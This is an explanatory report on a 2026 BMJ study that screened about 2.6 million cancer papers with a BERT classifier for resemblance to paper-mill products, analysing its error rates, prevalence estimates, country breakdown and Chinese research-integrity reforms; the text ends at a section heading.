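# Cancer papers flagged as resembling paper-mill products: the 2026 BMJ screen by country, cancer type, year and journal

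## How the screen worked and what a flagged paper is

Paper mills are businesses that produce research manuscripts, often fabricated, and sell them or places on their author lists. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 for titles and abstracts that resemble those of retracted paper-mill papers. The model flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. It was 36% for papers whose first author worked in China and 2% for papers from the United States. By cancer type, the share was highest for stomach (22%), bone (21%) and liver cancer (20%). It was above 10% for cancer biology and fundamental research, and below 2% for epidemiology and supportive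 care research. The share was around 10% for the largest publishers, Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, and reached 67% for the small publisher Verduci Editore. In the 10% of journals with the highest impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, the share passed 10% in 2022.

A flag means that a paper statistically resembles paper-mill products. It is not a finding of fraud. Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology (QUT), one of the study's four authors, called the tool "a scientific spam filter" in a QUT press release (2026). Like a spam filter, the tool goes by wording and flags some honest papers by mistake.

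### What paper mills sell, and why they reuse text

A mill can sell a finished manuscript to an existing research team, or it can sell places on the author list one by one, before or after a journal has accepted the paper. Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues (2024) write in *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* that some mills also offer editorial handling, peer review, replies to critics after publication, and citations to the papers they have sold. They warn that few people have studied these businesses directly, because the trade is covert and research on it can be risky. Much of the evidence comes from advertisements, interviews with a few buyers, and the papers themselves.

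The likely buyers of paper-mill papers are academics, students and clinicians who have to publish but lack the time, training or facilities for real research, according to *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022). Hospital doctors with publication quotas are under particular pressure because they spend their working hours treating patients. Some researchers also receive cash rewards for publications, which they can use to pay the mill.

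Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026), in *BuyTheBy*, collected 18,710 advertisements from seven mills and found a median price of $788 for first place on an article's author list and $420 for fifth. Prices for first place ranged from $57 to $5,631. Four of the seven mills never name the target journal, but they often state its rank and the databases that index it, which promotion committees presumably look at. *Fake publications in biomedical science* gives fees of $1,000 to $25,000 for a complete service, depending among other things on the journal's impact factor and whether the client wants invented experiments. None of the advertisements in *BuyTheBy* came from mills based in China or Iran, as Richardson pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you anywhere from $56*. These two countries have the highest flagged shares in the cancer screen, so the median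 of $788 may be a poor guide to what their researchers pay.

A mill that sells papers cheaply has to produce many of them, and studies of single genes in cancer are well suited to this. As Byrne and colleagues explain in their 2022 review, the usual experiments yield small datasets that a writer can invent with basic text and image software, there are some 40,000 human genes to choose from, and the same few experiments make sense for many kinds of cancer. For example, a writer with one template, 100 gene names and 20 cancer types has 2,000 possible papers.

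*Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* (Park, West and colleagues, 2022) provides some direct evidence of this kind of reuse. It examined 174 papers on 17 genes. Each paper reported the effects of reducing one gene's activity in cells from one type of cancer, and each gene typically appeared in eight papers on eight different cancers. Park and colleagues checked the short DNA and RNA sequences that the papers listed as reagents. In 75 of the papers (43%), at least one sequence did not match its description. Of those 75, 31 used the same faulty control sequence or a close variant. The sequence should have matched no human gene but probably targets *TPD52L2*. Teams working independently would be unlikely to make this error 31 times, although some could have copied it in good faith from an earlier paper. The 43% error rate does not apply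 to gene research in general, because Park and colleagues drew most of the 17 genes from papers already under suspicion.

Scancar and colleagues hypothesised that such templates extend to titles and abstracts, and that they could train a language model to recognise them there. Titles and abstracts are much easier to screen in bulk because millions are free to download, while full texts are often behind paywalls.

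### Building the corpus

Scancar and colleagues downloaded PubMed, the public database of biomedical literature, in March 2025, when it held more than 38 million records. They removed records whose abstracts were missing, cut short, unpunctuated or not in English, and the few with abstracts of fewer than 250 or more than 4,000 tokens (a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). That left 24.8 million papers. They then kept only papers from 1999 to 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 20.2 million.

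Next, the researchers kept only what PubMed classes as a "journal article" and dropped reviews, clinical trials, retraction notices and corrections, which left 17.4 million articles. Mills may well produce reviews and trials too, but the researchers left them out because they expected each type of manuscript to have its own templates and therefore to need its own model. The 9.87% figure thus applies to original research articles and not to trials.

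The last filter was a list of about 40 keywords, such as "carcinoma", "leukaemia", "tumour", "chemotherapy" and "oncogene". A paper entered the corpus if its title or abstract contained any of them, even inside a longer word, so "sarcoma" also matched "osteosarcoma". This left 2,647,471 papers in 11,632 journals. The researchers acknowledge that such a broad filter also includes papers that are only loosely about cancer. For example, a toxicology paper that mentions a carcinogen would qualify.

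### The training papers and their controls

The paper-mill examples used to train the model came from the Retraction Watch database, a public record of retracted papers and the reasons for each retraction, which held 64,457 entries in June 2025. Scancar and colleagues found 5,657 retracted papers in PubMed that carried the reason "Paper Mill", and 2,270 of these were also in the cancer corpus. A retraction notice had replaced the original text of 68 of them, which left 2,202 usable examples.

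These papers are only the mill products that someone caught. Retraction Watch staff assign the tag by reading the publisher's retraction notice, and publishers investigate in different ways and depths, so the evidence behind the tag varies. The set also leans towards papers on lung cancer, microRNAs and long non-coding RNAs (molecules that help regulate genes), and towards papers from Chinese institutions. Wiley is the most frequent publisher because of its subsidiary Hindawi. A model can learn little from this set about mills that have a different style or that no publisher has yet exposed.

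Genuine papers are harder to come by than one might think. A random sample of cancer papers would contain some undetected mill products, and a model trained on it would learn to treat those as normal. Scancar and colleagues therefore picked 2,202 control papers from places where they expected mills to be rare:

- About a third came at random from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway, countries with no paper-mill retractions in the Retraction Watch database.
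- About another third came from four prestigious journals, *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*, with first authors outside China, Taiwan and the three Nordic countries.
- Another 600 were among the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan.
- The remaining 101 came from Chinese institutions and had appeared in the same four journals.

The controls included Taiwanese and Chinese papers because so many of the mill papers have Chinese authors that a model could score well simply by recognising English written by native Mandarin speakers. Taiwan is mostly Mandarin-speaking and has only one paper-mill retraction in the cancer corpus, so its papers offered similar English with little risk of including mill papers among the controls. The researchers also looked up every control on PubPeer, a website where readers post concerns about published papers, and removed any that had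 drawn a complaint.

The two sets differ in more than their origin. The controls lean towards prestigious journals, highly cited work and Nordic institutions, and a model can use any of those differences to separate the sets. An ordinary, honest paper from a modest laboratory may look like neither set. Scancar and colleagues describe the controls as "proxies for quality research, not verified genuine papers" and concede that the choice is open to criticism. The small number of Chinese controls matters most for comparisons between countries.

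### From sentence scores to a flag

The model is BERT, a language model released in 2018 that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. Scancar and colleagues trained it further to classify text as paper mill or genuine. They compared it with five related models, some built for biomedical text, and chose it because it performed well and needed relatively little computing power. They used 3,082 of the 4,404 labelled papers for training, 771 for tuning the settings and 551 for testing.

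BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time and cuts off the rest, so the researchers split each title and abstract into sentences to avoid losing the end of long abstracts. During training, every sentence took the label of its paper. A generic opening line about how common lung cancer is would be labelled paper-mill text in a mill paper and genuine text in a control. Over thousands of papers, the labels on such lines should roughly cancel out, while those on wording that occurs mainly in mill papers should not.

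To screen a new paper, the program splits the title and abstract into sentences, and BERT gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it belongs to the paper-mill class. The program averages the scores and flags the paper if the average passes a fixed threshold.

The scores below are invented, as is the threshold of 0.70.

| Sentence | Paper A (invented) | Paper B (invented) |
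|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Background | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Methods | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Results | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Conclusion | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Flagged at 0.70? | Yes | No |

Paper B has the most suspicious sentence of all, a title that might have come from a template, but it isn't flagged because the rest of its abstract reads differently. Paper A is flagged because it scores fairly high throughout, though none of its sentences is as extreme. The order of the sentences doesn't affect the average. The researchers tested a method that took order into account and dropped it when it did no better.

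The total of 261,245 flagged papers depends on the threshold as well as the scores. At a threshold of 0.80, Paper A would not be flagged either. Scancar and colleagues chose a threshold that favoured specificity, the share of genuine papers that the model does not flag, and accepted that it would miss more mill papers. In tests on papers kept out of training, the model flagged 87% of the paper-mill papers and between 1% and 4% of the controls.

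The model analyses only text, not the figures, data, reagent sequences or peer-review history where investigators usually find proof. Nor does BERT show which features of the wording led to a high score. Scancar and colleagues list several possible explanations for a flag: actual paper-mill production, some other kind of misconduct, original work that a mill copied, original work modelled on a mill paper, or a mistake. Richardson and colleagues note that the topics in mill advertisements often imitate or plagiarise published articles, so an honest paper may resemble a mill product because the mill used it as a source.

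The corpus included the papers used for training and tuning, 1,926 of which were known mill papers. Even if the model flagged every one of these, they would make up less than 1% of all flags. The trained model and its code are not public because mills could use them to test manuscripts before submission, but the corresponding author will supply the list of flagged papers on reasonable request. Three journals from one major publisher already run the tool on incoming cancer manuscripts. A person then examines flagged manuscripts more closely, and the journals do not reject a manuscript because of a flag alone.

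### Sorting the papers into groups

To break down the total, Scancar and colleagues labelled each paper by country, publisher, cancer type and research area. The country is that of the first author's institution, so a paper by a first author in Shanghai and nine colleagues in Boston counts as Chinese. The mill, if there was one, may have been in a different country. Anna Abalkina traced the papers of a single Russian mill to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries. The publisher's name is a matter of record, but cancer type and research area took more interpretation. An AI labeller assigned them from the title, the abstract and PubMed's subject headings. A paper can belong to several research areas, so the flagged papers in each area add up to more than 261,245. Mistakes by the labeller would move papers between categories without changing the total.

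The flagged count is the number of flagged papers in a group, and the flagged share is that number divided by all the group's cancer papers. China ranks first on both measures, with 177,907 of its 497,672 cancer papers flagged, or 36%. The United States ranks second by count, with 10,511 flagged papers, because its researchers publish so much, but these are only 2% of its cancer papers. Iran ranks second by share, with 6,801 of its 33,935 cancer papers flagged, or 20%.

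The share of a group's papers that were flagged shows how likely a paper from that group is to carry a flag. The count is more useful to a publisher planning how many papers its staff would have to check, or to a reviewer who wants to know where most of the flagged papers in a pile come from. More than two thirds of all flagged papers have a first author in China. Neither the share nor the count measures how many of a group's papers are fraudulent, because any errors the model makes affect both.

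A 2025 bioRxiv preprint of the study gave slightly different figures from the article published in January 2026. Future Campus' *Paper Mills Blight Cancer Research* gives 35% for China and 39,000 flagged papers for Springer Nature, probably from the preprint, while the published article gives 36% and 40,293. The press coverage of July and August 2026 repeats the January results.

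## How often the flags are wrong

The model can flag a genuine paper or miss one from a mill. Scancar and colleagues measured how often it made each mistake in two tests. If the error rates from the first test held for the whole corpus, about 41% of the 261,245 flagged papers would be genuine, compared with about 8% at the rates from the second. Nearly all of this difference arises because the model flagged 4.4% of genuine papers in the first test and 0.9% in the second.

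### The two tests

The internal test used the 551 papers that Scancar and colleagues had kept out of training: 276 retracted mill papers and 275 controls. The external test used 3,094 suspected mill papers from online lists compiled by image-integrity experts, plus 3,100 new controls. The experts had found evidence of manipulated images in the suspected papers, so the labels in this test don't depend on what a publisher wrote in a retraction notice.

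| | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Mill papers that the model flagged (sensitivity) | 239 of 276 (87%) | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) |
| Controls that it left unflagged (specificity) | 263 of 275 (96%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |
| Controls that it flagged (false-positive rate) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |
| All papers that it sorted correctly (accuracy) | 502 of 551 (91%) | 5,771 of 6,194 (93%) |

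In the internal test, the model correctly classified 91% of all papers, genuine and suspicious, and identified 87% of the suspicious ones. QUT's press release mistakenly says that the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time". The release also describes the test examples as verified, which is not quite right, because Scancar and colleagues checked the labels only to a limited extent and acknowledge that some may be wrong.

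Accuracy is a poor guide here because it depends on the mix of papers in the test. Half the papers in each test came from mills. If only 10% had, a program that never flagged anything would have been 90% accurate.

The two false-positive rates differ by more than chance would explain. Scancar and colleagues did not compute confidence intervals, but the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 7.5% for the internal rate and 0.6% to 1.3% for the external one. A likelier explanation is that the external controls were easier to classify. Just under a third of the controls in the training pool came from Taiwan or China, whereas the external controls came from Nordic institutions and the four prestigious journals. If Nordic and prestigious-journal papers had the same low error rate in both tests, they would account for about two of the 12 false positives in the internal test, and the other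 ten would come from fewer than 90 Taiwanese and Chinese papers. This inference is rough because the numbers are small. Scancar and colleagues found that the 39 false positives from the two tests were too few to show a general pattern.

The internal rate is therefore the more cautious one to apply to the corpus, where nearly a fifth of papers have a first author in China.

### How many flagged papers really come from mills

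Sensitivity and specificity describe how well the model classifies papers whose origin is known. The probability that a flagged paper came from a mill is called the positive predictive value. It equals the share of flagged papers that come from mills, and it depends on how common mill papers are among all the papers screened.

If 10% of 10,000 papers came from mills, the model would flag 866 of the 1,000 mill papers and 393 of the 9,000 genuine ones at the internal rates. The predictive value would be 866 out of 1,259, or 69%. Scancar and colleagues give this figure as about 0.7 and note that about 30% of flagged papers would be false positives. At the external rates, which they did not use for this calculation, the model would flag 872 mill papers and 78 genuine ones, and the predictive value would rise to 92%.

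The same calculation for other starting points gives very different results:

| Share of papers that come from mills | Predictive value, internal rates | Predictive value, external rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 3% | 38% | 76% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 46% | 94% | 99% |

The 2% and 46% in the table are the lowest and highest shares of submissions that journals have reported as coming from paper mills, according to a 2022 publishing-industry report cited by Scancar and colleagues. Most flags could be false at a journal where mills send 2% of the manuscripts, but almost all would be correct where they send 46%.

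The 10% that Scancar and colleagues used is an assumption, and it doesn't fit well with the internal error rates. If 10% of the corpus came from mills and the internal rates applied, the model would have flagged 12.6% of the papers. It flagged 9.87%. One can instead start from the 9.87% and work backwards to the true prevalence, meaning the real share of mill papers in the corpus. The flagged papers consist of the mill papers that the model caught and the genuine papers that it flagged by mistake:

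flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Scancar and colleagues did not publish such a correction. The following figures come from putting their counts into the formula:

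- With the internal rates, the true prevalence is (0.0987 + 0.9564 − 1) / (0.8659 + 0.9564 − 1), or about 6.7%.
- With the external rates, it is (0.0987 + 0.9913 − 1) / (0.8720 + 0.9913 − 1), or about 10.4%.

If 6.7% of the papers in the corpus came from mills, it contains about 177,000 mill papers. The model would have flagged 153,000 of them, missed 24,000 and wrongly flagged 108,000 genuine papers, so its predictive value would be 0.59, lower than the published 0.7. If the share was 10.4%, there are about 276,000 mill papers, and the model would have flagged 241,000 of them, missed 35,000 and wrongly flagged only 21,000 genuine papers.

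Scancar and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 9.83% to 9.90% for the flagged share. The interval is narrow because the corpus is large, and it covers only random variation in which papers the corpus contains. The model's errors account for the gap between 6.7% and 10.4%, which is about 50 times as wide.

### Why one error rate cannot serve every group

Both corrected figures assume that the model makes mistakes at the same rate on all kinds of papers, but its results on US papers are inconsistent with this. The model flagged 2% of US papers, so even if all of those were genuine, its false-positive rate on US papers can't be much above 2%, which is less than half the 4.4% in the internal test. Applying the internal rates to US papers gives a true prevalence of about minus 3%, which is impossible.

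The same reasoning works for any group with a low flagged share. For example, the false-positive rate must be below 2% for epidemiology and for supportive care research. This upper limit is of little use when the flagged share is high, as it is for Chinese papers (36%).

The controls included some ordinary papers, but these came from Nordic institutions. Neither test measured the error rate on ordinary genuine papers from other countries, which make up most of the corpus. An honest study of one microRNA in stomach cancer, written in a second language at a provincial hospital and published in a middling journal, shares its topic, its methods and probably some of its phrasing with the mill papers in the training set. A control paper from *Cell* shares much less. The model may be very good at distinguishing *Cell* papers from mill products but much worse at distinguishing the hospital's study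 from them, and the published tests would hardly show this.

Liang and colleagues found that programs for detecting AI-generated text often misclassify the writing of non-native English speakers as AI-generated. Those programs are designed to detect something else, so their error rates can't be used to estimate BERT's, but the finding is a good reason to test any text classifier on ordinary writing by non-native speakers. As a step in this direction, Scancar and colleagues suggest verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand.

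False positives came up again in July 2026, after Barnett's group used the model in a later study of molecular oncology journals. Adam Day, founder of Clear Skies, a British company that develops tools to spot fake papers, pointed out that earlier research had found false positives with BERT and that it was unclear whether they affected the new results. Barnett replied that some of the flagged papers might be genuine, but that this would not change the overall trend in such a large sample. The exchange appears in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the later study.

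Barnett's reply is only partly convincing. A large sample evens out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove the bias if the model flags honest papers from one group more often than honest papers from another. Comparisons between groups are safest where the gap in flagged shares is much larger than any plausible gap in false-positive rates.

The model also missed mill papers from 2014 and 2015 more often than mill papers overall. Papers from those two years make up 25% of the 433 mill papers it missed in the two tests, but 8% of all papers in the tests. Even if all the 2014 and 2015 papers came from mills, the model would have missed about a fifth of them, compared with 13% of mill papers from all years.

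### How good the labels are

All of these error rates depend on labels that may be wrong. The "Paper Mill" tag is based on publishers' retraction notices, and publishers often deal with several problems at once. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 during investigations into suspected paper-mill activity and other integrity concerns. Retraction Watch staff have to judge from the notices which papers in such a batch deserve the tag.

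Some of the 3,094 "mill papers" in the external test, which came from the experts' lists, may not have come from mills. Manipulated images are evidence of misconduct, but a researcher can manipulate an image without a mill's help. The model flagged 87% of these papers, so it may be picking up wording that is common in dubious cancer research generally.

The controls could also include a few undetected mill products. A clean record on PubPeer doesn't rule this out, because most papers never get close scrutiny there. Cristina Candal-Pedreira and Alberto Ruano-Ravina write in *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026), a BMJ editorial on the cancer screen, that checking papers after publication depends on a small number of specialised sleuths. If some of the 39 flagged controls did come from mills, the model's specificity is higher than measured.

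Mill papers that nobody has caught are a bigger concern. Byrne and colleagues write that most discoveries of mill papers have been incidental, so knowledge of their features is probably incomplete and fragmented. The training set also depends on which publishers investigate. Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers after it bought Hindawi, so Hindawi papers are prominent in the set. Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina note that some journals may have little incentive to admit large-scale contamination, and that editors have sometimes been involved. Mills that work mainly through such journals would leave few retractions for a model to learn from.

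Some mills also sell papers that look quite different from the gene studies in the training set. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* reports that *Frontiers in Medicine* has rejected suspected mill papers that use public data. Some analysed NHANES, a large US health survey, and others used Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants to study causes of disease. A model trained mostly on papers about microRNAs and cell experiments may well miss such papers.

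The external test does little to settle this, because the experts' lists lean towards the same countries and topics as the Retraction Watch set. The 87% sensitivity applies to mill papers similar to those already known. In a looser check, the model flagged 72% of 873 papers with suspect reagents or cell lines, though not all of these were necessarily from mills.

A lower sensitivity would raise the corrected prevalence. As an illustration, if the model caught only 60% of all mill papers, the estimate would rise from 6.7% to 9.9% with the internal specificity and from 10.4% to 15.2% with the external one. More false positives among ordinary papers would lower the estimate. The true figure could therefore be below 6.7% or above 10.4%.

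### The earlier estimate of 3%

Scancar and colleagues compare their result with an estimate from a 2023 *Nature* news article that 3% of biomedical research papers come from mills. The Global Investigative Journalism Network reports a similar estimate by Adam Day, that mills produced up to 2% of all scientific works published in 2022 and closer to 3% of those in biology and medicine. Day added that the share could be much larger in some subfields, such as cancer.

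The two results are hard to compare directly because they come from different data, periods and detection methods. If the true share of paper-mill papers in cancer research were also 3%, a model with a sensitivity of 87% would have to flag about 7.5% of genuine papers to reach a flagged share of 9.87%. That rate is well above the 4.4% in the internal test, though just about within the test's margin of error.

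However, Day's estimate covers papers from a single year, and more than 16% of cancer papers from 2022 were flagged, according to QUT. If only 3% of that year's cancer papers came from mills, the model would have to flag nearly 14% of the genuine ones, about three times the internal rate. This seems unlikely for the corpus as a whole, given how low the rate must be for US papers. The share of mill papers in cancer research is probably higher than 3%, as Day expected, but the screen can't show how much higher.

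### The withheld model and the journals that use it

An outside researcher could settle some of these questions by running the model on a few thousand carefully checked, ordinary papers, but Scancar and colleagues have withheld it so that mills cannot test their manuscripts on it. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* says that, for the same reason, *Frontiers in Medicine* does not publish the signals that make its editors suspect a mill.

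The concern is reasonable, but secrecy probably gives limited protection. PubMed, the Retraction Watch database and the original version of BERT are public, and the study describes the training in some detail. A mill with a competent programmer could train a similar model and test its manuscripts on it. A critic would find an approximate copy less useful, because its errors could differ from those of the model behind the published figures.

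Critics could also ask Barnett for the list of flagged papers and investigate a random sample. If the sample were large enough and the investigation thorough, this would give the predictive value directly, without assuming a prevalence. But proof often requires raw data or the authors' cooperation, so some cases would remain unresolved.

The editorial on the screen is favourable but somewhat more cautious than the study. Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina call the work "a timely and necessary contribution" and write that large-scale detection "might be feasible", whereas Scancar and colleagues conclude that it is "feasible and effective". The editorial also proposes that journals display their retraction counts and rates next to their impact factors, and that researcher profiles on services such as ORCID clearly mark retracted papers and those with an expression of concern, a journal's public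 warning. Both measures depend on a journal's decision to retract a paper or warn about it, so a false flag from a language model would not by itself harm anyone's record.

Editors at the three journals that already use the model combine its result with other tools before they decide on a manuscript. They do not tell authors about a flag, because mills could use that information to adapt their templates, so an honest author can't contest the flag itself, only the concerns editors raise afterwards. Scancar and colleagues collected no data during the pilot, so there are no figures yet on how many flagged manuscripts were genuine.

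## Countries of flagged papers

Papers with a first author at a Chinese institution ("Chinese papers" below) make up 19% of the corpus and 68% of the flagged papers. Scancar and colleagues charted the 25 countries with the most flagged papers and gave figures in the text for seven. The table adds a row for all countries except China and a column showing each country's share of the 261,245 flagged papers.

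| First author's country | Flagged papers | All cancer papers | Flagged share | Part of all flagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 177,907 | 497,672 | 36% | 68.1% |
| Iran | 6,801 | 33,935 | 20% | 2.6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,607 | 10,308 | 16% | 0.6% |
| Egypt | 2,229 | 14,618 | 15% | 0.9% |
| Pakistan | 883 | 6,578 | 13% | 0.3% |
| Malaysia | 870 | 6,615 | 13% | 0.3% |
| United States | 10,511 | 420,000 to 700,000 | 2% | 4.0% |
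| All except China | 83,338 | 2,149,799 | 3.9% | 31.9% |

The US total is a range because the article gives only a rounded share, 2%. The row for all countries except China includes any papers whose country the researchers could not identify.

The model flagged Chinese papers at about nine times the rate of papers from elsewhere, which was 3.9%. If it had flagged Chinese papers at 3.9% too, the total would have been about 103,000 papers. The overall figure of nearly 10% therefore depends heavily on whether the flags on Chinese papers are right.

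Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Malaysia have high shares of flagged papers but publish few cancer papers. Together they account for 12,390 flagged papers, slightly more than the United States. Their order by share means little, because Saudi Arabia and Egypt are within random error of each other, as are Pakistan and Malaysia. The chart selects countries by count, so a country with very few cancer papers could have a higher share than Iran and not appear.

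### What the first author's country shows

The country label doesn't show who else paid to be listed as an author or what the first author's native language is. A researcher from Shanghai who works at a hospital in Texas is counted under the United States.

The country label also doesn't show where the mill operates. In Abalkina's *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), the Russian mill's customers worked at more than 300 universities around the world. When a mill sells the places on a paper one by one, the buyers may never have met, and the first author is probably the one who paid the most. The country label would then describe only that customer.

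Mill papers from China, by contrast, seem to have few foreign co-authors. *Retracted papers originating from paper mills* (Candal-Pedreira, Ross and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,182 papers that the Retraction Watch database listed as paper-mill retractions by June 2022. Of these, 96.8% had authors from Chinese institutions only, and just eight papers combined Chinese authors with American or German ones. In papers like these, the first author's country is also the co-authors' country, so it is a fairly good guide to where the customers work.

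### Evidence from retractions and images

The retraction study by Candal-Pedreira and colleagues is the clearest precedent for China's position at the top of the table, but it isn't independent of the screen. It counted papers tagged "Paper Mill", and Scancar and colleagues trained their model on a later set of papers with the same tag. A model trained mostly on Chinese mill papers will tend to flag more papers like them.

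The experts' lists in the external test don't fully solve this problem. According to Candal-Pedreira and colleagues, Retraction Watch staff also consult PubPeer and a list of probable mill papers compiled by Elisabeth Bik, a specialist in detecting image manipulation, and other investigators. The tag and the lists therefore draw partly on the same group of people, who may have looked hardest at the same kinds of papers.

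The 2022 study found at most 13 paper-mill retractions from Iran, the total for all the countries it didn't list separately, compared with 17 from India. The model learned from a 2025 version of the database, which includes many later retractions and probably more Iranian ones. It still can't have had many Iranian examples compared with Chinese ones, yet it flagged a fifth of Iranian papers. Either the Iranian papers share features with Chinese mill products, or the model flags papers for something that honest papers from both countries have in common, such as their topics.

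Retractions for any reason give a broader picture:

- *Recent trends*, a study of retractions with a focus on oncology, counted 21,568 retracted papers in all fields by the end of 2022. China had 6,608 (31%), the United States 2,079, India 1,166 and Iran 907.
- *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* took account of how much each country publishes. Among the 20 countries with the most publications, China, India and Iran had raised odds of retraction in 2020 to 2022. The United Kingdom and France had lower odds throughout the period from 1999 to 2022.
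- *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found that 401 of 581 retracted papers on these tumours (69%) had a first author in China. The United States had 68 and India 47.

The 69% for tumours of the nervous system is close to China's 68% share of flagged papers, and both studies assign papers by first author. But the retractions cover errors and misconduct of every kind. The retracted American papers are also much older, with a median publication year of 2011, compared with 2019 for the Chinese ones. India fits the pattern less well, because it stands out in all three retraction studies but Scancar and colleagues don't name it among the countries with high flagged shares. Its retractions may have other causes, or its mills may write in a style the model doesn't detect.

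Retraction counts also depend on which publishers investigate. *Mapping retracted articles and exploring regional differences in China, 2012–2023* found between 253 and 325 retracted articles a year by authors in China from 2012 to 2018, and 5,668 in 2023. Mass retractions account for much of that rise. About 8,200 of 9,600 articles retracted by the publisher Hindawi had at least one co-author in China, according to a report cited in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*. Even in 2023, retractions equalled about 0.5% of the 1.07 million papers Chinese researchers published that year. If a third of Chinese cancer papers came from mills, publishers would have caught very few of them.

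*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* also offers evidence that a bias against Chinese writing can't explain, because it is based on images. It looked for problems such as duplicated images in animal studies of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Of the articles with problems, 87.7% had a corresponding author in China, though part of that share reflects how many of the studies in this field come from China.

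### Why doctors and academics buy papers

In China, hospital doctors are the best-documented customers of paper mills. In the study by Candal-Pedreira and colleagues, the first author's main affiliation was a hospital for 909 of the 1,182 retracted mill papers (77%) and a university for only 15%.

The promotion system gives these doctors a reason to buy papers. *Which Contributes to Clinical Performance* describes a career ladder with four levels. Doctors reach the lower two, resident and attending doctor, mainly through examinations. To become an associate chief or chief doctor, they must pass an appraisal of their whole record, in which publications are prominent. According to *The Association of Attending Physicians' Publications and Patients' Readmission Rates*, teaching hospitals attached to medical schools also require papers in indexed journals from the people they hire, and link bonuses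 to the journal's impact factor. Caixin Global's *China was the source of 370 retracted scientific papers, Nature reports* (2021) reports that mills target Chinese doctors because they are under pressure to publish and lack time for research.

Surveys suggest that many doctors have considered breaking the rules. In *Professional title promotion among clinicians* (2016), 78% of 6,953 respondents had seen people use improper means to gain promotion, and 44% said they would consider illicit means themselves. The questions covered more than buying papers. In a survey published in 2024, 53.7% of residents at 17 large hospitals in southwest China admitted to at least one form of research misconduct. The most serious category, which 49% admitted to, ranged from inventing results to falsifying references, so it probably includes some fairly minor offences.

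University researchers face similar demands. *Low Quality Studies Belie Hype about Research Boom in China*, published in Scientific American, draws on interviews with 19 young researchers and scientists. They needed at least half a dozen papers in indexed journals within five years, as well as national funding, to have much hope of a tenured post at a top university. Iranian universities also count journal articles towards promotion, and many have required them for a doctorate, but there is much less evidence about who buys papers in Iran.

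Sami, in *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives* (2026), quotes Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, who calls the paper-mill trade "literally organized crime" and says that basing careers on publication counts predictably leads to bad behaviour. This is a good explanation of why mills find customers in China. It doesn't show how many of the flagged papers came from mills, because the same pressure also produces honest but formulaic papers, which the model could flag too.

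### China's reforms and their results

The Chinese government has tried to weaken these incentives since 2020, when it banned cash rewards for publishing papers. Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* reports that institutions were also to assess researchers by the quality of their work, rely more on expert peers and give credit for papers in Chinese journals.

Two years later, some specialists doubted that much would change. In *China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'*, a researcher named Shu told Times Higher Education that the education minister and other senior administrators had risen through a system that measures performance by paper counts and international rankings, and so had little reason to push for reform.

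More recent measures rely on punishment as well. At a press conference in September 2026, vice science minister Qiu Yong described a campaign against retracted papers that involved misconduct, and action against researchers who buy papers and the websites and online shops that sell them. The Chinese business news site 每经网 (2026) also reports in *科技部* that 123 universities and research institutes are piloting new ways to evaluate researchers. A national database of serious offenders lets officials check the records of people who apply for grants, prizes or membership of the national academies.

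The National Health Commission, which oversees hospitals, now publishes individual cases. In July 2026 it announced 28 cases of fraud in medical papers (中新网, *涉数据造假、论文买卖等 国家卫健委通报28起医学论文造假违规案例*, 2026). A separate batch of paper-mill cases followed that month (Xinhua, *第五批涉“论文工厂”学术造假行为调查处理结果公布*, 2026), and 12 more came in November. In one of the November cases, an author at Dalian Central Hospital had bought a 2017 paper on a microRNA in breast cancer from a mill (科学网, *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果*, 2026). The hospital withdrew the author's awards, reclaimed the prize money, and barred the author from publicly funded research projects for ten years and from promotion for six.

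The cases confirm that hospital staff in China have bought papers of the type in the training set. Other authors bought only the experimental data or paid a mill to submit the manuscript. A model that uses only titles and abstracts might miss such papers if the doctors wrote the text themselves. However, the published cases number in the dozens, compared with 177,907 flagged papers, and in the Dalian case punishment came nine years after publication.

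There is little evidence yet of what the reforms have achieved. The number of flagged papers from all countries peaked in 2022, two years after the ban on cash rewards, but many of those papers may have been in preparation before the ban. Looking for an effect would require yearly figures for China, which Scancar and colleagues did not publish. Retraction counts are a poor substitute because the record number of retractions in 2023 were mostly of papers from earlier years.

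### How the model could penalise Chinese papers

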